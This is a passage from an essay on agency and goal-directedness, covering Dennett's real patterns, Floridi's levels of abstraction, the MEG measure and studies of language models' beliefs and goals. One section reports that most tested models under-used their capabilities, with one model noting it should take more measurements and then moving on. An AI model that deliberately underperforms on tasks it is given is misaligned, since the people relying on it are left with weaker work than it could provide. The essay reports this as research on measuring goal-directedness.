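On the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The triangle that reached the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is still classified as an agent because the balloon is so hard to reach. The triangle that changed its mind is classified as an agent only if we allow agents to change goals. If they have to keep the same goal throughout, the agent's figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14 and a device becomes more probable.

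The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, but the calculation only compares two descriptions, so it can't show that both are bad. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have given a figure of 138.6, which is better than the figure for either description.

The result for the wall-following path also depends on which goals Orseau and colleagues compared. They admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think its simple turning rule removes the appearance of agency. All four goals they included were balloons, however, so they never tested avoiding walls as a goal.

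In the general version of the theory, shorter descriptions get more weight, which helps to explain why we can have reason to take the intentional stance even toward a purely reactive system. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a neural network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. To describe the network as a device, we would have to list a great many apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can say in a few words that it wants to win. We had the same reason to ascribe a single desire to MENACE instead of describing its 300 matchboxes. For the thermostat, over which Dennett's account and Floridi and Sanders's disagree, the two descriptions are about equally short, so Orseau and colleagues put it "on the knife edge".

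Weighting by length causes a problem, though, because any agent can also be described as a device. A computer program that plans how to reach a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so the device's rule can simply include a planner. The planner adds the same length for every goal, and this extra length matters less as we observe more behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But their theory doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they would have to penalise goals as well, for example by counting their length twice. The system's behaviour doesn't determine how large these penalties should be. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

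### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it compares a goal with random choice instead of with a rival set of rules. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. We first choose a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We then need to know what behaviour to expect from a mouse with this goal. A mouse may pursue cheese and be bad at it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it on average, so as to assume nothing about the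 mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this behaviour has the form

P_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(d′, s))

Here s is the situation, d is an action, U(d, s) is the expected utility of that action in that situation, and the sum runs over the available actions. β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the better action.

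Finally, we choose the β that best predicts what the mouse really does, and subtract the result of guessing. If π is its actual behaviour and there are n actions, then for a single decision

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log P_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

where E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is then ln 2, the average log probability is −0.50 as against −0.69 for a coin flip, and the gain is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, or ln 2, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

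MacDermott and colleagues prove that random behaviour scores zero, that multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. The last result rules out one of the trivial ascriptions that McGregor and colleagues found for every system. Dennett's lectern also scores zero if staying put is the only thing it can do, because log(1/n) is then log 1, which is zero. But if we describe it as choosing at every moment between staying and leaving, it scores the full 0.69 for the goal of staying where it is. The measure therefore gives Dennett's verdict on the lectern only if we first assume that leaving is not one of its options.

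MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program has to get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and a wind sometimes blows it upwards. They took programs that chose well and increased how often they moved at random from 10% to 90% of the time. The programs' scores fell towards zero, both for the real goal and for the best-fitting goal, which a neural network searched for.

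Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Programs that played perfectly got lower scores for the real goal, because when more kinds of behaviour succeed, success is weaker evidence that a program is aiming at anything. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the programs always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were the only goal.

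### A heater controller

A heater controller is a simpler case, and we can work out its scores by hand. Suppose it can either heat or not heat, and the room is cold half the time and warm half the time. The comfort goal gives +1 for heating a cold room or not heating a warm one, and −1 otherwise. The controller takes the +1 action 90% of the time.

With these payoffs, the recommended action has probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Prediction is best when this probability is 0.9, which makes β about 1.10. The average log probability is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with −0.693 for a coin flip, a gain of about 0.37 nats per decision.

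A controller that always heats takes the optimal action for the comfort goal only when the room is cold, which is half the time, so the best β is zero and so is the gain. For the goal "hotter is better", it always takes the optimal action and scores the full 0.69. The first controller scores zero for that goal because it heats only half the time.

The same machine can also score differently for the same goal. If we move the controller that always heats to a colder house, where the room is cold 90% of the time, it takes the right action for comfort 90% of the time and scores 0.37, the same as the controller that responds to the room. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence on circumstances, noting that two almost identical programs can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different parts of their environment.

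The score also depends on the payoffs. If being cold is twice as bad as being too warm, the controller that always heats scores about 0.05 nats for comfort even in the original house. A controller that heats only warm rooms scores 0.69 for comfort, because MEG treats reliably doing the opposite of what a goal recommends as equally goal-directed. For the same reason, the copy of MENACE that learns to lose could score well for the goal of winning. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

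The most troubling result is the 0.69 for "hotter is better", because a heater whose switch has jammed on would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues know that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so they consider only goals about other variables, such as the temperature. This doesn't help when an action always has the same effect on the variable. The comparison that Orseau and colleagues make would work better here than a baseline of coin flips, which is easy to beat, because "always heat" is a very short rule that predicts the jammed heater perfectly.

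Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further difficulties with the mouse. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Each goal gives a different utility function, and the mouse's path through one maze may fit all of them. They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from the smell, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor nose. When agents reason about each other like this, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree. They say that MEG measures what evidence a set of variables provides, and that a low score may only mean we left out the variable the system cares about.

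### Reference frames and levels of abstraction

Abel and colleagues hold that we can measure agency only relative to a reference frame. This frame is the set of choices an observer makes about each mark of agency: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables determine whether the system is the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation.

To illustrate the boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Suppose the heater's controller always follows its temperature sensor, which is wrong 10% of the time. If we draw the boundary around the controller alone, its input is the sensor reading, it always takes the best action given that input, and it scores 0.69 for comfort. If we include the sensor, without changing the hardware, the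 input is the real temperature, the system makes a mistake 10% of the time, and it scores 0.37.

Choosing causal variables is much like choosing a level of abstraction. Abel and colleagues rely here on earlier work on discovering agents in causal models, which found that the result depends on which variables the model includes, as with the traffic light and its button. They also describe Dennett's stances and Marr's levels as different levels of abstraction, though they do not use Floridi's definition.

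A reference frame contains more than a level, however. Floridi and Sanders keep their three criteria fixed and let the observables vary, whereas Abel and colleagues also let the observer choose what it takes to satisfy a criterion. Two people who recorded the same temperatures and actions could still disagree about whether "hotter is better" is a meaningful goal for a heater. They would share a level of abstraction but use different frames. Levels have the advantage of an exact definition, which Abel and colleagues have not yet given for frames.

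Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, while Floridi thinks we can judge a level by how well it serves a purpose. Abel and colleagues do suggest narrowing the choice by preferring frames that predict or explain more, which they describe as a formal version of the intentional stance. Dennett's idea would then be a way of choosing between frames. Comparing the frames would still require something like MEG, which itself assumes a boundary, a set of variables and a baseline.

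### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and many chatbots run on one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) divides the question of whether these models have beliefs and desires into two: whether they have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

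They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares. A probe could in principle work out the position itself from a record of the moves, but when researchers altered the activity that represents the board, the model's predicted moves also changed. The model did equally well on games with an opening move left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games.

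Goldstein and Levinstein use findings like these to answer several sceptical arguments. One is that the models are "stochastic parrots", which only learn to predict the next word and so have no reason to represent anything else. They reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Knowing some physics, for example, makes it easier to continue a sentence in a physics textbook.

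They are much less sure that models have dispositions to act. A model produces text, and they ask whether this text is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Othello-GPT shows why representation is not enough. It keeps track of the board, but it learned to continue lists of moves, and this evidence does not suggest that it wants to win.

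A sceptic can reply that the evidence about representation does not show that models have beliefs either. People who believe that it will rain take an umbrella, cancel the picnic and turn down a bet on sunshine, and the belief helps us predict them because it affects so many of their choices. If a model gives one probability of rain when asked for a number but acts on another when asked for a decision, an internal state that correlates with rain would be a poor guide to what it does. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how models behave, which researchers have begun to measure.

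### Whether a model is trying

The obvious way to measure whether a model pursues a goal is to see how well it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that this confuses not trying with not being able, and they include MEG in this criticism. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

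GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres but averages only 16.5, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random picking, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if it made the best use of its measurements.

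Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing it separately on the parts of a task, such as finding the height of a single block from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task with the same accuracy. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and moved on without taking more.

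The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash near the top. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its capabilities allowed. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The method is more useful than the ranking because it can distinguish between descriptions that fit the same behaviour. The simple chess program could have overlooked its opponent's replies or not cared about them, and we could not tell which from its moves. Testing a capability on its own at least lets us find out whether the system has it. This assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one, as Everitt and colleagues admit. They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early could be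 pursuing a different goal very well, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do. Similarly, a heater can score nothing for comfort but full marks for heat.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also look inside the model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

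The model succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model associated keys with progress in games. To predict these mistakes, we would have to ascribe to the model some interest in keys as well as the goal it was given.

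Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity before it began to reason. The probes recovered a coarse map, with the rough positions of the model and the goal but few details of the walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. They conclude that many of the failures came from a bad map, not from a lack of goal-directedness, and that behaviour alone is not enough to assess an agent's goals.

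This follows Dennett's advice to look for a false belief before giving up on rationality, but it takes the belief from the machine's internal activity rather than from what the machine ought to believe. However, across grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid but only 82.5% were right on the recovered map. The real grid therefore predicts the model better overall, perhaps because the probes blur what the model represents. Altering the activity at single layers also failed to change the moves, so it is not yet clear that the model uses the recovered map.

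### One number for a belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test directly whether a model's answers are as consistent with one another as a belief would require. For each case, they suppose the model has an unobservable degree of belief z between 0 and 1, and try to predict all of its answers from z alone.

There are 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. Each case has 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The decisions come in equivalent forms. A model may be told to act if the probability is above one third, told that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or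 loses one. Someone who thinks the probability is 40% and wants the best average result should act in all three.

For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes | z) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)). The probability of a yes therefore has to rise with the degree of belief, and it passes one half at a threshold that depends on α and β. This restriction matters because a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers if we were free to decode it however we liked. It does the same work as Dennett's demand that we ascribe beliefs by a rule and not simply to fit what we have seen.

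Smolin and Wilder infer z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, they could also accurately predict answers in an area, or for a form of decision, that they had not used to fit the formula. A single question about the probability gave them over 90% of the above-chance predictive success that they got from all the other answers together. Representing the belief with two numbers did not noticeably improve the predictions.

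These results partly answer the sceptic, because the best models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder observe that people do this too, and it need not be irrational for someone who dislikes risk.

It is less clear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. Two copies of the same model can therefore read the same patient's record and reach different conclusions, and we predict a copy better from its own earlier answers than from another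 copy's. For these questions, the belief seems to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. We could call z an estimate instead of a belief and make the same predictions, just as Datteri would call the thermostat's target temperature a goal without ascribing a desire to the thermostat. We also learn little about desires from the experiments, because the prompts specify the payoffs. To find out whether a model has lasting goals of its own, we would have to predict what it does when nobody has told it what to want.

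## Whether agency is a fact about the system

Abel and colleagues hold that agency is relative to choices an observer makes. Neither Dennett nor Floridi makes the stronger claim that things are agents only in somebody's description of them, though their reasons differ.

Dennett (1991) asks in *Real Patterns* whether beliefs really exist. The answer matters for agency because, on his account, we treat something as an agent by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He complains that philosophers allow only two answers: beliefs exist, like viruses, or they don't, like banshees. He had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith found it obvious that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are real.

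Anyone can define an abstract object of this kind. Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. Dennett thinks the useful ones have a better claim to be called real, and he turns to patterns to explain what makes them useful.

### Bars and noise

Dennett prints six pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars. His program adds noise by altering some of the dots at random. In frame D the bars are almost perfect, and in frame F there is so much noise that nobody can see them.

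To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett asks how many bits it would take to send the frame to someone else. Sending the colour of every dot in turn, which he calls the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Describing frame D as ten rows of alternating bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will reproduce it.

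The more noise a frame contains, the less its pattern shortens the description. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list takes about 2,250 bits, which is more than the 900 in the bit map. A more efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern, though the saving is small. When half the dots are wrong, no code helps. The same program made frame F and the other frames, but Dennett does not say that F contains an invisible pattern, because he thinks a pattern is something that an observer could in principle recognise.

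Different observers may find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones expects plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown finds order in what Jones treats as noise and follows a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less work, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how much an error matters and how much calculation is practical.

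Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates the trade-off with the sixteen-digit string 0110111001101110. He scores each rule for producing the string by adding the rule's length to the number of digits it gets wrong. Writing 01 eight times scores 2 + 10 = 12, writing 01101111 twice scores 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string scores 16, so the second rule is best, with the lowest score. He omits a better rule, writing 01101110 twice, which makes no mistakes and scores 8. By Dennett's definition, that pattern is in the string whether or not anyone lists it.

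### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life to move from dots to beliefs. The game is played on a grid of squares, or cells, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, all the cells follow the same rule, which depends on their eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, a cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on. Otherwise it turns off or stays off.

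Three cells in a horizontal row are on, and everything around them is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

Someone who applies the rule to every cell can predict the grid perfectly, which is the physical stance with no uncertainty. But some predictions don't require this. A group of five cells called a glider recovers its shape every four ticks, one square further along the diagonal, so we can predict that in 400 ticks it will be a hundred squares to the south-east, as long as nothing gets in its way, without working out the steps in between. Another configuration, the eater, destroys gliders and repairs itself. Cells only go on and off, so strictly nothing in this world moves,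 yet it seems perverse to deny that there are gliders.

Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. A self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10¹³ cells, and on a screen with cells a millimetre wide it would be three kilometres across and look like a hazy glow. Such a computer could run a chess program. Someone who knew this and knew which groups of cells stood for which moves could predict the next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and break the machine.

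The example does not quite fit the definition, because the first state of the grid and Conway's rule already give a complete and very compact description of everything that follows. Thinking about chess instead mostly saves us calculation. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes a later definition by James Ladyman and Don Ross that deals with this by comparing the logical depth of descriptions, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a description to the data.

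The example also assumes that someone has worked out which groups of cells stand for which moves. If we could choose this code freely, we could probably read a game of chess into any large enough jumble. According to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks compressibility is not enough because it leaves out interpretation. He proposes asking how short a program could do the interpreting, a test that would count against a code made up to fit.

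Ladyman argues in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is also misleading because we can find a glider only in the cells, whereas the things science counts as real turn up in several independent kinds of measurement. Scientists accepted atoms, for instance, once different experiments agreed on how many there are in a given amount of a substance. Beliefs may pass this test better than gliders do. If a woman thinks it will rain, we can find that out from what she says, what she carries and what she is willing to bet.

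### Mild realism

Dennett calls his own position mild realism and puts it in the middle of a scale of five philosophers. Jerry Fodor is at one end. He holds that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, written in a "language of thought". On his view, the patterns we notice in people's behaviour are blurred effects of a clean pattern inside them, just as Dennett's program started with clean bars and added noise.

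Dennett replies with another set of frames, which he made by scattering black dots at random around five evenly spaced centres. He repeatedly dropped a tiny window onto the frame and made the dots inside it match the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step drew a bar. Similarly, evolution and learning may give people roughly rational habits without writing rules of reason into the brain, much as a bird's wing suits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

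At the other end, Paul Churchland expects that neuroscience will find a much better pattern and that we will then give up talk of beliefs. Dennett agrees that a description in terms of nerve cells would predict some of what we now treat as noise. But it would be so long and hard to use that he would bet against anyone adopting it in place of talk of beliefs.

Richard Rorty stands close to Churchland on the scale. For him the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish belief ascription from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. The difference, Dennett says, is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

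Dennett also thinks real patterns have effects. A restaurant that puts up a sign saying "Free Lunch" will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the colour of the letters will matter less than what people take them to mean. To predict the crowd, we need to know which belief the sign produces, and Dennett counts finding that out as discovering a cause.

### Two interpretations of Ella

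Davidson's view lies between Fodor's and Dennett's. Dennett traces his disagreement with Davidson to W. V. Quine's thesis, which both accept, that two manuals for translating a language could differ and both be correct. Davidson thinks such differences are harmless, because two interpretations of someone's thoughts are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

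Dennett thinks the interpretations can differ much more than that. He imagines Jones and Brown each working out what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Suppose each makes 100 predictions about her. They agree on 86 and are right about 80 of those. On the other 14 they disagree, and each is right 7 times, with no pattern in who is right. Each is right 87% of the time, and neither can use his failures to improve. When Ella orders steak after Jones predicted lobster, he treats the error as noise, and Brown does the same with his own errors. Dennett holds that this could go on indefinitely, even if they disagree about something as grave as whether Ella will take her own life. In that case, he says, no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs.

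The simple chess program raised a milder version of this difficulty, because "it overlooks your replies" and "it doesn't care about your replies" imply the same moves in every position. Ella's interpreters, by contrast, make different predictions but do equally well. Dennett grants that examining her brain just before she orders might show who was right, but says that we would then have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, from which we could always have predicted both men's errors.

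Dennett does not think all interpretations are equally good. If someone insists that Ella did not know the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and needs a further story to explain that mistake, the interpretation is simply wrong. Only interpretations that are short and reliable over the long run can tie for best.

### Floridi's liminal realism

Dennett starts with data and asks which patterns are in them. Floridi holds that an observer must choose a level of abstraction before there are any data, so he is more cautious about what we can say of the system itself. He says we design our models of a system rather than discover or invent them, because they depend on observables we chose, while the data still rule out many models we might have liked.

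Floridi takes the idea from Immanuel Kant. Kant discussed pairs of arguments that seem equally good, such as an argument that the world has a beginning in time and an argument that it has none. Floridi thinks both are mistaken because they treat the world as finite or infinite independently of any level of abstraction, and he advises, "do not ask absolute questions, for they just create an absolute mess". In his view, being finite or infinite is a feature of the interface through which we examine the world, and we may adopt different interfaces for different needs.

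Floridi places his method between internal and external realism. Internal realism holds that the kinds and structures we find in the world depend only on our conceptual schemes. External realism holds that they belong to the world and don't depend on our schemes at all. Floridi's method moves away from internal realism without reaching external realism, and he suggests the name "liminal realism", from the Latin word for a threshold.

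Floridi says we can rank levels by how well they cohere with other levels, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet our initial demands for explanation and prediction, so the choice of level is not arbitrary. For example, an observer who brings Rome's three traffic-light colours to Oxford has no value for red and amber shown together, so her level is worse than one with four values. Floridi compares the levels in a gradient to crossword answers, whose fit with one another does not prove them right but leaves few alternatives. Still, we understand a system only through our models of it, and he says that adequacy and coherence "are the most we can hope for".

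### Could every observer be wrong?

Suppose the chess player in the Game of Life exists, and everyone who looks at it sees only a glow. On Dennett's account, they are all wrong if they deny that it is an intentional system, because there is a much quicker way to predict it that none of them has found. People can also all make the opposite mistake and believe in a pattern that is not there.

These two mistakes are not equally easy to correct. We can show that a pattern exists by producing a short description of the data. But as Gładziejewski notes, there is no general method for calculating the length of the shortest description, so failing to find a short one does not show that the data are random. Any strange object that we have dismissed as a mere thing could still fit a stance we have not thought of.

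For Floridi, all the observers using a given level of abstraction can be mistaken about a system. If everyone who watched MENACE, the matchbox machine, stopped after ten games, they might all think that its play never changes, and a longer series would correct them. But if marine biologists recorded only the weight and colour of octopuses, they would find no agent and would have said nothing false. Floridi could criticise their level for making poor use of the animals in front of them. Dennett could say that they had missed a fact, which seems closer to what most people would think.

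### Could two incompatible ascriptions both be right?

Dennett says there may be no fact about which of two conflicting interpretations is correct, as long as they predict equally well. In his example, Jones and Brown agree that Ella is an agent and differ only on what she thinks, but nothing in his argument limits it to disagreements of that kind. Orseau and colleagues found that describing a thermostat as an agent takes about as many words as describing it as a device. If neither description predicts better, Dennett should say there is no further fact about which is correct.

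Floridi answers that opposite verdicts from different levels, like those on the spam filter, do not contradict each other. Davidson's point about thermometers is slightly different. We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit, just as we can convert Peter's measurements in feet into Ann's measurements of the same person's height in metres. But we cannot convert "MENACE adapts" at the tournament level into "MENACE does not adapt" at the system level.

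Within a single level, Floridi does not allow a tie like the one over Ella. If Ella orders the steak when Jones's model excludes it, Jones has to revise the model, perhaps by allowing for error explicitly, and Brown will have to do the same a week later. Dennett lets them both keep their models and accept some wrong predictions.

### Would there be agents if nobody described them?

Tyrannosaurs stalked prey long before anyone could describe them. Dennett can still call them agents, because their behaviour would have been far easier to predict from what they could see and what they wanted to eat. He says that patterns we cannot perceive, but other creatures might, "would be there all along". On his view, such patterns depend on observers only in that somebody could in principle have recognised them.

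For Floridi, whether a tyrannosaur was an agent depends on the level of abstraction (LoA) at which we ask. At ours, we can reconstruct enough of the animal to say that it responded to its surroundings, moved without being prompted and learned from experience, so it was an agent. We choose the level, but whether the tyrannosaur met the criteria at that level does not depend on us, or on anybody having watched it at the time. Floridi will not say whether it was an agent independently of any level, since, as he puts it, "Nature does not know about LoAs either."

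Floridi also does not limit levels of abstraction to human beings. Animals, plants and even measuring instruments deal with the world through some selection of data, and a thermometer has its level built in. A smaller dinosaur fleeing a tyrannosaur therefore had its own level, through which it dealt with the tyrannosaur. Whether that level included anything like our idea of an agent is a separate question.

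### Is mild realism stable?

Smith's complaint about centres of gravity is a version of the best-known objection to Dennett, that he slides between instrumentalism and realism. If ascribing a belief is a useful simplification, then a complete physical account would leave out nothing true. But Dennett also says that anyone who refuses to take the intentional stance misses a pattern that is really there. His wording had shifted between the two positions since 1971, and in *Real Patterns* he declined to choose between the labels, leaving that to anyone who still found them helpful.

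Dennett can defend himself by saying he is a realist about whether a description of Ella is short and predicts well, which would be a fact even if nobody had thought of the description. He can add that when two descriptions are equally good, there is no fact about which one states her real beliefs. These claims are compatible, but they do not give Fodor the single list of her beliefs that he wants.

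Physics provides some support for this position. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box of water. Our theory of its atoms does not mention fluids, but the theory of fluids works extremely well, and physicists can derive much of it from the behaviour of atoms. Wallace thinks it is more sensible to accept that something is real if a theory that includes it predicts and explains enough than to follow the instrumentalist, who would call the fluid only a convenient way of talking. Atoms are not fundamental either, so the instrumentalist's reasoning would also apply to them, and eventually to physicists. Wallace admits that his view leaves some questions open, such as what it means to say that there are so many patterns in something as unfamiliar as a quantum field.

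McAllister, by contrast, argues that Dennett is not realist enough, because if any pattern is real, they all are. We can write any data set as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. Oceanographers do this with the height of the sea, attributing a large bulge at the equator to the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys to uneven gravity, and small local differences to tides, winds and currents. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise, but each has a cause. Astronomers once ignored the marks that ozone leaves in the spectra of stars, and another researcher later used them to work out how much ozone had been in the atmosphere.

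He also argues that compression is a poor test of what has a cause, because it depends on how much noise accompanies the pattern. Suppose a good chess program sends its moves through a faulty cable that replaces most of them with random legal moves. The program is unchanged and still affects the output. But with enough noise, the description "it is trying to win" would no longer shorten the record of its moves.

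Dennett had in effect already met this case in frame F, where his program produced the bars and noise destroyed them. He said the frame no longer contained a pattern, whatever had gone into making it. He could likewise say that the moves going into the cable are those of an intentional system but the moves coming out are not. McAllister wants to know which patterns are evidence of some cause, while Dennett wants to know which ones we can use to predict. For questions about agency, Dennett's restriction seems worth keeping. If all patterns were equally real, the lectern's desire to stay where it is would be as real as the chess player's desire to win, and calling a pattern real would not help us tell them apart.

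### Where the purpose comes from

Floridi's ranking of levels faces a different objection. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas denies that there are natural levels. He also finds the level that Floridi and Sanders use to pick out moral agents too artificial and too simple to be a natural account of morality. If he is right, the ranking depends on a purpose that does not come from the system.

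Floridi's standards for ranking levels lead to opposite conclusions about whether MENACE is an agent. If we rank levels by how much information they give, the system level comes first, and MENACE is not an agent at that level. If we instead want a level that suits people who cannot open the boxes, the tournament level comes first, and there MENACE is an agent.

Floridi can accept most of this. He agrees that nature has no levels, and he defines a model as something we develop at some level for some purpose. He asks us to state the purpose, and once we have, we don't get to choose which levels serve it well. This is a good answer to the charge of relativism, because two people with the same purpose can find out which of them is wrong. It doesn't settle a disagreement between people with different purposes, and it means that we can't call MENACE an agent without saying what we want to know.

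Dennett's test cannot provide a ranking without a purpose, even though the length of a description does not depend on what anyone wants. The test compares descriptions of the same data. People who record only the moves and people who also count the beads have different data, and the shortest description of each does not determine which data to collect.

Floridi leaves open why some levels of abstraction, including our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, seem privileged. Dennett's partial explanation is that we mostly don't decide how much error to accept to save effort, because our genes and culture settled it long ago under pressure to predict other people and animals quickly. This would explain why nearly everyone describes a hungry dog in terms of what it wants. The description still serves our purpose, not the dog's, and a creature that lived at a different speed, or had nothing to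 fear from dogs, might reasonably describe it differently.

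## From agent to moral agent

People who say that a hungry dog wants its dinner do not usually call it wicked for stealing food, so a moral agent seems to need something that a mere agent lacks. Floridi and Sanders think it needs very little more, while Dennett thinks it needs much more. So when a machine kills someone, they may disagree about the machine itself, or only about what "moral" means.

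### H and W

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count an agent as a moral agent if it can perform such an action. The criterion only identifies what we can judge, so they leave open whether to judge an action by its results or by the intentions behind it.

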